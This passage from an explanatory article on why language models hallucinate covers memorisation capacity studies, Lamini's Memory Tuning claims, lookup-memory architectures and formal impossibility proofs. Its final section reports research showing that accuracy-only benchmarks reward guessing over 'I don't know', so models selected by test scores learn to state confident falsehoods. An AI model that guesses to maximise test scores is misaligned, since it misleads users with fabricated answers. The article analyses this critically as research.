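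The comparison with 50% is doubtful as well. That figure is the best accuracy that the customer's own teams had reached with retrieval and careful prompting, and Lamini doesn't say whether they measured it on the same questions. The "hallucinations" in the advertisement are all the wrong answers. Some of these, such as invented columns, come close to hallucination as defined here, but a query based on a misreading of the analyst's question is a different kind of mistake.

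Lamini also reported 100% accuracy in sorting thousands of documents into 900 categories and 88% accuracy in recommending items from a database of 50,000 products. It did not publish the data or any comparison for either result. Even at face value, the second result means 12% of the recommendations were wrong.

The company didn't pursue the approach for long in this form. CRN's *AMD Hires Team Behind Instinct-Boosting AI ISV Lamini* reports that AMD hired Lamini's chief executive, Sharon Zhou, and several employees in 2025. Gregory Diamos, the other founder and the paper's last author, had left the year before. AMD's venture arm had invested in Lamini, which ran its software on AMD chips.

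### The price of a hundred epochs

Li and colleagues also estimate what it would cost to train a model with 400 billion parameters for 100 epochs. They arrive at 3.43 × 10²⁴ operations, or about three months on 350,000 of AMD's MI300X chips running at 45% of their maximum speed. These two figures contradict each other. An MI300X can perform about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with the 16-bit numbers commonly used in training, and 90 days have about 7.8 million seconds, so the chips would perform

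350,000 × 1.3 × 10¹⁵ × 0.45 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations.

This is about 470 times the printed total. The printed total would be right only if each chip averaged about 1.3 × 10¹² operations per second, roughly a thousandth of its maximum.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The Chinchilla recipe calls for about 20 tokens per parameter, or 8 trillion tokens for this model. One epoch would then take about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, and 100 epochs about 1.9 × 10²⁷. The hardware estimate is therefore reasonable, but the printed total is too low to cover even a fifth of one epoch.

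The electricity cost is also consistent with the hardware estimate. Li and colleagues assume a power draw of 350 megawatts, which comes to 756 million kilowatt-hours over 90 days. At 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $68 million, which matches their figure. This covers only electricity, not the chips.

The least certain number is the 100 epochs. It comes from fine-tuning on part of a benchmark, and Li and colleagues assume that it would also be enough for trillions of tokens. They don't test this, or check whether a model of this size can store so much text.

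### Which hallucinations memorisation could remove

A model can get selected facts right without memorising its whole training text. Suppose a company has a million questions and answers about its product codes, each pair about 100 tokens long. Training on them for 100 epochs means processing 10 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3. If Li and colleagues are right that this does little harm to the rest of the model, the company could remove hallucinations about its codes at a modest price. It would need a correct list of the codes and would have to train the model again when they change.

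This is consistent with Kalai and Vempala's theorem, which describes a limit on how a calibrated model can handle facts that aren't in its training data. Li and colleagues give an example of such a fact, a random 32-character product code for an imaginary cheese dip called "Gouda Life". If the code appears in the test set but not in the training set, they write, the model has no way to learn it. More epochs wouldn't help, because they would repeat the same data without the code.

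The simple memorising algorithm that Kalai and colleagues describe correctly answers every question whose answer is in its training data. Memory Tuning could at best do the same. The algorithm's error rate can still be close to the singleton rate, because it guesses when it has not seen the answer.

To avoid these errors, a model would have to answer "I don't know" when it has no stored answer. Memory Tuning doesn't train it to do this, and training on new facts may make it less likely to do so. Before being trained on new facts, the Llama model that Pletenev and colleagues used declined to answer 3,189 of their 21,036 questions, about 15%. After training on ten or more new facts, it declined at most five times in each version for which they report figures.

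## How much a model can memorise, and at what cost

Memory Tuning can remove hallucinations only if a model has room for the facts and can learn them without losing others. Li and colleagues write that a language model should be able to memorise at least as many facts as it has trainable parameters, which would mean tens to hundreds of billions for models like Llama 3. Independent measurements give lower figures for most kinds of fact.

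### Capacity in bits per parameter

These measurements are in bits because some facts contain more information than others. A fact with four equally likely values contains 2 bits, and one with a thousand contains about 10.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The values are random, so a model has to memorise them, and its accuracy can be used to calculate the minimum number of bits it has stored. Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

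Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on increasing numbers of random sequences, each 64 tokens long and containing 704 bits. The amount a model stored stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters, for instance, stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

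Repetition may partly explain the higher figure. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps on 2,048 sequences at a time, so each sequence in a dataset of 36,000 would appear more than 50,000 times. Their models also only had to reproduce exact strings, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li varied the wording of their biographies.

The following table applies these rates to a model with 8 billion parameters, the size of the Llama 3 model that Li and colleagues used. Allen-Zhu and Li measured the rate of 1 bit after 100 repetitions instead of 1,000.

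| Kind of fact | Bits per fact | At 1 bit per parameter | At 2 bits | At 3.6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day and month of birth | 8.5 | 0.9 billion | 1.9 billion | 3.4 billion |
| Full birth date (67,200 possible) | 16 | 0.5 billion | 1 billion | 1.8 billion |
| Whole invented biography | 47 | 170 million | 340 million | 620 million |
| Random code of 32 letters and digits | 165 | 48 million | 97 million | 170 million |

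If the model stored one fact per parameter, every row of the table would show 8 billion facts. At 2 bits per parameter, that is correct only for facts with about four possible values. The table overstates how many facts a real model can store, because it leaves out the bits needed for people's names and assumes the whole model is used for one kind of fact. A real model also needs parameters for grammar and reasoning. Guo and Li argue that such general knowledge gets priority in training because it reduces the loss more than random facts do.

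Even so, a billion birth dates is a lot. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model with about a trillion parameters could memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, in 100 epochs, or passes through the data. Models of that size now exist. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to its technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Training for 100 epochs is harder than reaching that size.

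### How often a model has to see a fact

Allen-Zhu and Li count exposures, the number of times a model trains on a fact in any wording. One pass over a large collection of web pages might expose a model to the name of the US capital a million times, but to a detail from the minutes of a town meeting only once. Models stored 2 bits per parameter with 1,000 exposures but only 1 bit with 100, which supports the central idea of Li and colleagues that one epoch is too little for rare facts.

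Allen-Zhu and Li's results also suggest that 100 epochs may not be enough. The 1-bit figure comes from training data that consist entirely of useful facts. When they added seven junk tokens for every useful one, models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures. Even after 1,000 exposures, these models stored 1.3 times less than models trained without junk had stored after 100. A fact that appears once in ordinary web text might therefore need many hundreds of epochs. A remedy that takes less compute is to start every useful passage with a marker, such as the name of the website. With the marker, models stored half as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures as models trained without junk, rather than a twentieth, because they learned which sources were rich in facts.

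Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed the learning process step by step, mostly in a model with 44 million parameters. They also used invented biographies, and tested the model on sentences it hadn't seen, so that word-for-word memory wouldn't help. The model went through three phases:

1. It quickly learned how common each value is, for example which birthplaces occur how often.
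2. It then stopped improving for a long time. It knew the general statistics but nothing about any particular person.
3. Finally, it began to link people to their own birthplaces, employers and so on.

The length of the second phase grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data, probably because a model needs several biographies of the same person to learn that a birthplace belongs to that person. During this phase, the model also develops the internal connections that carry information from a name to the position in the text where it predicts the answer. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that the final model doesn't retain the facts it trains on before these connections exist.

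When some people appeared much more often than others, the second phase became shorter, but the model then learned about the rare people more slowly. Training on a small group first and on everyone afterwards worked better than any fixed mixture tested, so repeating some facts can help a model learn others.

In the second phase, the model spread its probability over all plausible values, which is the best it can do for people it has never seen. When it began to learn about individuals, it also began to hallucinate, making confident but wrong predictions about unseen people. It was still less confident about them than about people it had learned about, so a system could in principle use the difference to decide when to abstain.

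How well a model memorises exact wording also depends on repetition. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that models reproduce more of their training text word for word when they are larger, when the text is repeated more often in the training data and when the prompt is longer. Morris and colleagues removed all duplicates from a collection of web text, so that each passage appeared only once, and trained small models on it. When the collection was large enough, the models correctly completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen.

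### Learning new facts after pretraining

Memory Tuning adds facts to a finished base model. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how adding facts affects a model's recall of facts it has already learned. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions based on Wikidata, such as "Where is Paris located?"

To test which facts the model could already recall, the researchers gave it each question with each of ten sets of worked examples. For each set, they took the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They called a fact unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct, which was the case for 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on data sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

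The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped after 5 to 10 epochs, when accuracy on a separate set of questions was highest, the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and the unknown ones barely reduced its accuracy. After 50 epochs it had learned all the examples, and the unknown ones reduced its accuracy much more. With only unknown facts in the training data, accuracy across all test questions fell from 37.5% at the early stop to 25.8% after 50 epochs. On questions the original model had reliably answered correctly, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. A model trained only on such well-known facts still got 98.4% of these questions right after 50 epochs.

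The harm also spread to other kinds of question. Learning the locations of one set of places could make the model worse at naming company founders, although the drop was less than half as large as on the kinds of question in the training data.

This seems to contradict the finding of Li and colleagues that memorising random strings left other answers mostly unchanged. But the two experiments differ in several ways:

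- Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of unknown facts while keeping everything else the same, and report accuracy for each kind of test question. Li and colleagues print a handful of answers.
- Li and colleagues tested general questions, such as whether all mammals are vertebrates. Gekhman and colleagues tested specific facts about people, places and organisations, which are probably easier to confuse with newly learned ones.
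- A random 32-character string doesn't look like an answer to an ordinary question. Gekhman and colleagues considered using invented facts but decided against it, because a model might treat them differently from real ones.
- Li and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only an adapter. This may protect old knowledge, but Pletenev and colleagues also trained an adapter and still saw scores on other questions fall.

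The evidence from Gekhman and colleagues is much stronger, although it comes from a single model that is several generations old. It is especially relevant to Memory Tuning, which deliberately trains until the loss is close to zero. Stopping training early avoids the harm, but then the model hasn't learned the new facts.

Gekhman and colleagues think that a model trained on answers it has no basis for learns a habit of guessing. Zucchet and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that new facts overwrite old ones. When they fine-tuned their model on biographies of new people, it lost much of its knowledge of the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data helped only partly. They found the same pattern in a tiny network that only links inputs to outputs and can't have learned a habit of guessing. Both effects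 may occur in a large model.

In another test, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". Half of the training examples were unknown. Multiplying their accuracy figures by the share of questions answered gives these results:

| Label for unknown facts | Length of training | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Early stop | 0% | 43% | 57% |
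| Correct answer | 50 epochs | 0% | 39% | 61% |
| "I don't know" | Early stop | 41% | 36% | 22% |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 44% | 34% | 21% |

The new labels reduced wrong answers by more than half and correct answers by only a few percentage points. Longer training also did little further harm. Both explanations predict these results, since the model is no longer trained to store new facts or to guess. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta took similar findings into account when post-training Llama 3, by keeping the examples consistent with what the model had already learned.

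### Why a short memory produces false positives

A model without room for every fact could forget some of them and answer "I don't know". The theorem that Guo and Li published in February 2026 explains why the usual training loss favours a different solution. In their setting, a model must classify each statement by whether it belongs to a fixed list of facts. Any statement not on the list counts as false, so missing training data can't be the cause of errors.

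The idea comes from Bloom filters, a method from 1970 for checking whether an item is on a list without storing the whole list. Suppose a program keeps only a short fingerprint of each valid product code. It will accept every valid code, but also any invalid code that shares a fingerprint with a valid one. The shorter the fingerprints, the more often this happens.

A counting argument gives the exact trade-off. Suppose that *n* of *u* plausible statements are true, and that a model accepts all the true ones and a share *q* of the false ones. This narrows the set of statements that could be facts from *u* to about *qu*. Narrowing it this much takes log₂(1/*q*) bits per fact, so a model with *b* bits per fact must accept about 2⁻ᵇ of all false statements.

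With 6.6 bits per fact, the model accepts 1% of falsehoods as facts. For birthdays, this means it can't distinguish about four of the 364 wrong dates for each person from the right one. With 20 bits per fact, it accepts about one falsehood in a million. But if there are a million falsehoods per fact, as in the diary example, it still accepts about one falsehood for every fact.

Guo and Li prove that if a model's score is a probability and training uses the usual loss, the best use of limited memory gives all facts the same high confidence. Most false statements get a confidence of zero, but the rest get the same confidence as the facts, so any cut-off low enough to accept a fact also accepts these false statements.

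Abstention still helps if the model gives up facts during training instead of filtering its answers afterwards. By Guo and Li's formula for yes-or-no decisions, a model with 6.6 bits per fact could lower the share of falsehoods it accepts from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 40,000 by rejecting half of the facts. But the share can't reach zero unless the model rejects everything or its memory grows without limit as the number of plausible statements grows.

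In Guo and Li's experiments, small transformers memorised about 15,000 random strings of 15 letters. As predicted, the transformers gave some strings that weren't on the list the same high confidence as those that were. Guo and Li also trained adapters for a 2-billion-parameter model on either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. These adapters used 14–22% more memory than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. Pretraining made the ISBNs quicker to learn but didn't reduce the memory they needed.

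The adapters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trained parameter, far below the 2 bits that the small transformers reached. They may be able to hold more than they stored in this task. But if Lamini's 2 billion extra parameters stored no more bits each, they would hold only 2 to 3 million of its 32-character codes, not a billion.

The theorem doesn't give a hallucination rate for any chatbot, because nobody knows how much of a large model's memory goes to a given kind of fact, and because judging a statement is a different task from answering a question. The theorem also applies only to facts without any pattern. Guo and Li see their result as support for Li and colleagues' recommendation of extra training on important facts, since this makes a model devote more memory to them.

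### Models with a memory to look things up in

Since late 2024, several teams have given models extra parameters that work like a lookup table. This resembles Lamini-1, but the memory is part of the model from the start of pretraining, and the teams don't train it to zero loss on each fact.

In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues at Meta (2024) replaced up to three of a model's layers with a shared table of millions of entries. Each entry has a key and a value, both learned in training. For each token, the model finds the keys that best match its current internal state and adds up their values. Because the model uses only a few entries at a time, a bigger table needs hardly any more computation.

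They tested models that each use about the computation of an ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters. NaturalQuestions consists of questions that people typed into Google, and TriviaQA of quiz questions, for which the score gives partial credit:

| Model | Total parameters | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.3 billion | 7.8% | 32.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1% | 31.5 |
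| Memory layers, 1 million entries | 3.4 billion | 13.7% | 42.9 |
| Memory layers, 64 million entries | 139 billion | 20.8% | 62.1 |

A mixture-of-experts model also uses only some of its parameters for each token, but in these experiments adding parameters hardly improved it. The largest memory nearly tripled the ordinary model's score on NaturalQuestions, but the model still failed to give the expected answer to almost four fifths of the questions. In a bigger model, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, memory layers raised the score only from 25.2% to 27.1%. Berges and colleagues measured accuracy but not abstention, and they mention fewer hallucinations only as a hope for future work.

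*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a DeepSeek design that looks up short phrases instead. Engram converts the last two or three tokens into addresses in a large table and fetches the entries stored there. A gate reduces the influence of entries that don't fit the context. An ordinary model may need six layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" is one particular person, and a table can supply part of this information immediately.

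Cheng and colleagues compared two models, one with Engram and one without, that had 26.7 billion parameters each and used the same amount of computation and the same training data. Engram raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 48.8% to 50.7%, and on PopQA, which has many questions on little-known subjects, from 19.2% to 19.4%. It raised the score on a reasoning test by 5 points. The table seems to help mainly by reducing the work other layers have to do, rather than by storing answers to rare questions. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) likewise notes that the gate opens for names and fixed phrases.

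DeepSeek has since built Engram into a released model, V4.1-Flash, which has 196 billion Engram parameters and 552 billion others. Its base model answered 42.3% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly, compared with 30.1% for the older V4-Flash (284 billion parameters) and 55.2% for V4-Pro (1.6 trillion). The training data and much of the design also changed, so these scores don't isolate Engram's effect. But V4.1-Flash matched or beat V4-Pro on two programming tests, while scoring 13 points lower on these factual questions. Better data and design can apparently make up for size more easily in programming than in recalling facts, as one would expect if facts take up space in a model's parameters.

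### Four kinds of false answer

No single argument covers all of these errors. Which one applies depends on how the fact relates to the training data:

| The fact is | Example | Main explanation | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent from the data | a stranger's birthday | Kalai and Vempala's theorem | abstaining or looking it up |
| in the data once | a detail in the minutes of a meeting | too few exposures | repetition, as in Memory Tuning |
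| in the data often | the title of a well-known paper | limited or damaged memory, or errors in the data | more memory, better data |
| derivable by a rule | the number of Ds in DEEPSEEK | a poor fit between model and task | a better model, or writing out the steps |

Kalai and Vempala count the facts that appear only once in the training data to estimate how many others are missing from it. Their theorem gives no reason for a model to get the counted facts wrong, and their memorising algorithm states them correctly. Real models often get these facts wrong because one exposure is too few to memorise them, and Li and colleagues explain these errors better than the theorem does.

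Li and colleagues' explanation is weaker the more often a fact appears in the training data. If a model has seen a fact thousands of times and still gets it wrong, training it for another hundred epochs is unlikely to be the best remedy.

### Invented references

Invented references to books and papers are a good test of this division, because the singleton rate can't explain them. The measurements allow a rough check of Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that limited capacity partly causes them.

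A reference with authors, title, journal and year has about 40 tokens. Llama 2's average loss is about 2.5 bits per token, so at that rate a reference contains around 100 bits, and a hundred million references would contain 10 billion bits. At 2 bits per parameter, they would fit into 5 billion parameters. By this estimate, they would take up only a tiny part of the largest current models.

But that rate requires 1,000 exposures, and many papers have far fewer than 100 mentions. With 100 exposures and seven junk tokens for every useful one, Allen-Zhu and Li's results imply about 0.05 bits per parameter. The same references would then need 200 billion parameters, more than most models have available for them. Limited capacity could therefore plausibly explain hallucinations about papers with a moderate number of mentions, but not about the most famous ones.

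Guo and Li's theorem adds a reason why a model that can't retrieve a reference might output a false one instead of "I don't know". A model that has stored references in too little space will assign some false ones as much confidence as real ones. Their experiment with ISBNs comes closest to testing this, although titles, unlike ISBNs, can be partly predicted from a book's subject.

What people ask for may also explain part of the puzzle. When a lawyer wants a court case that supports a particular argument, the model needs the link between the case and the argument. That link may appear once in the training data or never, even if the case itself appears thousands of times. Sometimes no such case exists. Requests of that kind belong with the absent facts, and a larger memory wouldn't help with them.

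## Proofs that some errors remain under any training

The arguments so far depend on what training rewards or on how much a model can store. Other proofs use neither premise and treat a model as any program that answers questions or learns from examples. They concern whether such a program could avoid errors altogether, often with unlimited data, memory and time.

### The diagonal argument

Xu and colleagues imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer. A model is a program that always finishes and outputs something. Training shows it questions with their correct answers, for as long as the developer likes. The proof then constructs a set of correct answers that the models can't learn:

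1. Number all possible questions 0, 1, 2 and so on. This works because every question is a finite string of characters.
2. List the models in the same way. The list can be infinite, and it can include every program whose running time grows no faster than some power of the question's length, which covers all current language models. Each model appears many times, once for each number of training examples it might have seen.
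3. Ask model 0 question 0, model 1 question 1, and so on. Define the correct answer to each question as something other than what that model answers.

With three models and two possible answers, the result could look like this:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **A** | A | B |
| Model 1 | B | **B** | B |
| Model 2 | B | A | **A** |
| Correct answer | B | A | B |

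Every model is wrong on the question that shares its number. The mathematician Georg Cantor used the same diagonal argument in the 19th century to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others.

The order of the list keeps the construction from being circular, even though a trained model's answers depend on the correct answers it has seen. Model *n* has seen at most *n* examples, so if training takes the questions in order, the proof has already fixed all the answers that model *n* learned from.

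A small change to the proof gives every model infinitely many errors. If the correct answer to question *n* differs from the answers that models 0 through *n* give to it, then model 5, for example, is wrong about question 5 and every question after it.

The proof starts with a list of models and then constructs a truth that contradicts them. For any particular truth that a computer can calculate, some program gets every answer right. The theorem therefore shows that no training method can learn every conceivable truth, but it doesn't show that every model must be wrong about the actual world. Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it, but real facts such as birthdays and capital cities aren't chosen to contradict a list of programs. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the proof offers little insight into probabilities and doesn't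 explain errors on problems a model can compute.

They do name some real tasks that are too hard for current models, such as listing all strings of *n* letters that use only two different letters. There are 2ⁿ of these strings, over a million when *n* is 20, so a model whose running time grows more slowly than 2ⁿ will fail once *n* is large enough. But the failure would be an unfinished list, which is hardly a plausible falsehood.

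A better example is whether a given computer program will ever stop running, which is the kind of question programmers do ask. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this question correctly for all programs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model which always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a table could store the right answers for those, and the model and the table together would do what Turing proved impossible. However, a model could avoid ever being wrong by running the program for a minute, answering "yes" if it stops, and otherwise saying "I don't know".

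Xu and colleagues also allow for abstention when they discuss their result, although their formal definition doesn't. They say their main theorem doesn't apply to models that look things up in a database or use other tools, because such models get information about the truth from outside their training examples.

### Infinitely many errors can be rare

A model can fail on infinitely many inputs and still err rarely. Suppose that half of all the questions people ask are the same question, a quarter are a second one, an eighth are a third, and so on forever. A model that answers only the 20 most common questions correctly makes infinitely many different errors, but it errs about once in a million questions. Mohsin and colleagues call hallucination "pervasive rather than exceptional" because every model fails on infinitely many inputs, but that conclusion doesn't follow.

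Suzuki and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They describe a training method whose error probability can come as close to zero as one likes, whatever the truth is and however often people ask each question. The training data have to meet three conditions:

- The training questions are independent random draws from the same source as the users' questions.
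- Every answer in the training data is acceptable.
- There are enough examples. To know in advance how many are enough, one also needs a limit on how often people ask very long questions.

The method is rote memorisation. The program stores every question with its answer and returns an empty text for any question it hasn't seen. Very long questions are rare and there are only finitely many short ones, so the program will eventually have seen almost everything that people ask. The theorem counts the empty text as an error, but under the usual definition it is an abstention, so this program would never hallucinate.

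If questions use an alphabet of 27 characters and at most 0.4% of them are longer than 100 characters, the formula requires about 3 × 10¹⁴⁹ examples to guarantee an error rate below 1% with 99% confidence. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that if nothing is known about the truth, the data requirement must grow exponentially for every method. They expect real models to need much less data because language has patterns.

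Their theorem answers the diagonal argument, but it doesn't show that developers can make errors negligible with the data they have. It is also compatible with Kalai and Vempala's lower bound. The memorising program fails only on questions missing from its training data, but those questions can have a large total probability for any data set that exists.

### Generating only valid statements

The diagonal argument requires a model to answer every question. A model that chooses what to write has an easier task, which *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes as a game. A "language" here is an infinite set of strings, which one can think of as all the true statements in some possible world. The players know a numbered list of candidate languages, which may be infinite. An adversary secretly picks one and reveals its strings one at a time, so that every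 string eventually appears. After each string, the algorithm must try to output a new string from the language, and it is never told whether it succeeded.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm wins this game for every such list, meaning it makes only finitely many errors. This is surprising because Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 showed that for most lists no algorithm can work out which language the adversary picked.

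An example shows why generating is easier. Suppose the language is a sequence of evenly spaced whole numbers that goes up forever and may also go down forever. If the adversary reveals 5 and 8, the algorithm can safely continue with 11, 14 and 17, because every candidate that contains 5 and 8 also contains these. But it can never be sure where the sequence starts, or whether it starts anywhere, because the adversary could always reveal a lower number later.

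The general algorithm does the following at step *t*:

1. It takes the first *t* candidates and discards those that lack a string the adversary has revealed.
2. Of the rest, it keeps each candidate that lies entirely inside all the remaining candidates before it on the list.
3. It outputs a new string from the last candidate it has kept.

The algorithm never discards the true language. It discards any earlier candidate that lacks a true string once the adversary reveals that string, so eventually every earlier candidate left contains the whole true language. From then on, the true language passes the second step, and every later candidate that passes lies inside it. The algorithm's output is then always valid, although the algorithm does not detect when it has reached this point.

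In general, there is no limit on how long this takes or how many errors come first. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that if the examples are drawn at random instead of chosen by an adversary, the probability of failure falls exponentially with the number of examples, but at a rate that depends on the unknown source.

This is consistent with Kalai and Vempala's result. The algorithm isn't calibrated, and the list of candidates lets it infer new truths from old ones, which the regularity assumption rules out. The list also lets it keep producing new statements without hallucinating, which is impossible for arbitrary facts by the innovation theorem.

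### The price in breadth

The algorithm may avoid errors by generating only from an ever smaller part of the language. Kalavasis and colleagues ask whether a generator could also have breadth, meaning that it can eventually produce every true string it hasn't yet seen. In the number example, a generator with breadth would have to include numbers below the lowest one revealed if the sequence goes down forever, but those numbers are false if the sequence starts at that lowest number.

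Kalavasis and colleagues prove that no generator that writes token by token can both have breadth and avoid falsehoods for any list of candidate languages on which Gold and Angluin's task is impossible. If the generator's possible outputs exactly matched the unseen part of the true language, someone could compare them with each candidate, string by string, and identify the true one. The proof requires a way to check whether the generator could ever produce a given string, which they show is always possible for token-by-token generators. They report that Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju later found a list for which no generator of any kind can both have breadth and avoid falsehoods.

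This standard is demanding because a generator fails it by leaving out a single true string or by being able to produce a single false one, however improbable. It therefore gives no minimum error rate. Measuring the share of the true language that a generator covers is less strict, and makes the loss from avoiding errors look much smaller. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei have found an algorithm that, for every numbered list of candidates, eventually makes no errors and still covers at least half of the true language. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the adversary may reveal the other half itself.

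### When errors never stop

Some collections of languages, like the real numbers, are too large to number 1, 2, 3 and so on. For these collections, Panigrahi and colleagues study the hallucination rate, which they define as the long-run share of steps at which the algorithm's output is wrong.

In one of their collections of languages, the errors never stop but become rarer. The strings are placed on an infinite tree that branches in two at every node. The first node holds one string, the nodes on the next level hold two each, then three, and so on. A language consists of all the strings along one endless path. Once the adversary reveals a string from a node, the algorithm knows that the node's other strings are true as well. It has to guess only when the adversary has revealed all of a node's strings, and the adversary can then always take the branch the algorithm did not guess. After 5,050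 steps the adversary has used up at most 100 nodes, so at most 2% of the outputs are wrong. After 500,500 steps, at most 0.2% are wrong.

Panigrahi and colleagues prove that for every error rate above zero, up to 100%, there is a collection of languages for which that is the lowest rate any algorithm can achieve. For a rate of 25%, for example, a node could hold 276 strings, 76 of which belong to every language whose path passes through the node. Each of these languages also contains some 24 of the other 200, and any 24 are possible. An algorithm can be right 75 times out of 100 by using the predictable strings, but the adversary can make all its other guesses wrong. If the collection consists of all infinite sets of whole numbers, nothing is predictable, and the adversary can make every guess wrong.

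The difference between these collections resembles the difference between systematic and arbitrary facts, and the minimum error rate depends on how much is arbitrary. But these rates don't apply to chatbots, because the adversary picks the facts after seeing the algorithm's guesses, whereas a stranger's birthday doesn't depend on a model's output. The rules also force the algorithm to output a string at every step. In both tree examples, the algorithm can detect when it has run out of safe strings, so it would make no errors if it could output "I don't know" at those steps.

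### Detecting hallucinations from true and false examples

Even if developers can't prevent every error, they may hope to detect errors automatically. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. Their detector sees a series of true statements and can check whether a model could produce a particular statement. It must eventually settle on a final answer about whether the model can produce anything false.

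They prove that a detector given only true statements as examples can succeed on exactly those lists of candidates for which Gold and Angluin's task is possible. If the task is possible, the detector can identify the true language and compare the model's outputs with it. Conversely, a working detector can be used to test each candidate language as if it were a model. The true examples rule out candidates that lack a true statement, and the detector rules out those that contain a false one. The first candidate to pass both tests is the true language.

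In the number example, a model that can output every whole number never hallucinates if the sequence contains all of them, but it hallucinates if the sequence starts at −3. No matter how many true numbers the detector receives, the next one might be lower than all of them.

Labelled false statements remove this difficulty. If the detector sees every possible statement, each marked true or false, it only has to flag the model when the model can produce one marked false. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every list of candidates. Kalavasis and colleagues show that such labels also make it possible to generate with breadth and without falsehoods. True examples alone cannot rule out a candidate that contains all the true statements and some false ones, but in both cases an example marked false can.

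Pretraining supplies no such labels, so both teams see their results as support for human feedback in post-training. The theorems don't show how much feedback would be enough. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong. For arbitrary facts, the number of false examples needed could be very large, because learning that one date is not a stranger's birthday still leaves 365 possible dates.

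Their detector also checks for something less useful than what users would want to know, which is whether a model can ever produce a falsehood. Any model that gives every string some probability can. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying detectors that instead check whether the share of hallucinations exceeds a chosen limit.

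## Why trained models still guess

An assistant could avoid the lower bound on hallucinations that applies to calibrated base models by saying "I don't know", which is why OpenAI says that hallucinations are not inevitable. Assistants still guess, and Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the tests that developers use to judge their models, most of which reward a guess over "I don't know".

### Guessing under accuracy scoring

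Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best response, however unsure the model is. A question has a finite number of plausible answers, at least one of which is correct, so their chances of being correct add up to at least one. At least one answer must therefore have a nonzero chance of earning the point, which makes guessing that answer better than saying "I don't know".

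On 10,000 questions about strangers' birthdays, a model that always guesses would score about 27 points on average while making about 9,973 false statements, but that still beats the zero points it would get by always abstaining. The same reasoning applies to a model with web search whenever the search finds nothing.

The proof identifies the best strategy for a test but doesn't show that models follow it. Kalai and colleagues argue that models do because developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by test scores, and so over time favour models that guess.

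To see how common this scoring is, the team reviewed ten benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) from four leaderboards in June 2025. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", including the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" might get only a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair reply with some hallucinations gets a 5 or 6.

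The count of nine somewhat overstates the problem for factual questions because it includes benchmarks that have little to do with recalling facts. SWE-bench tests whether a model can write working code, and IFEval tests whether it follows instructions such as avoiding commas.

Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more hallucination tests would help, because abstaining lowers a model's scores on other tests. By contrast, a single test can stop a model from opening too many replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower its other scores.

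### The threshold rule

Many human exams discourage guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers, as the American SAT used to. Say a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error costs *L* points. If a model's answer has a chance *q* of being right, its expected score is

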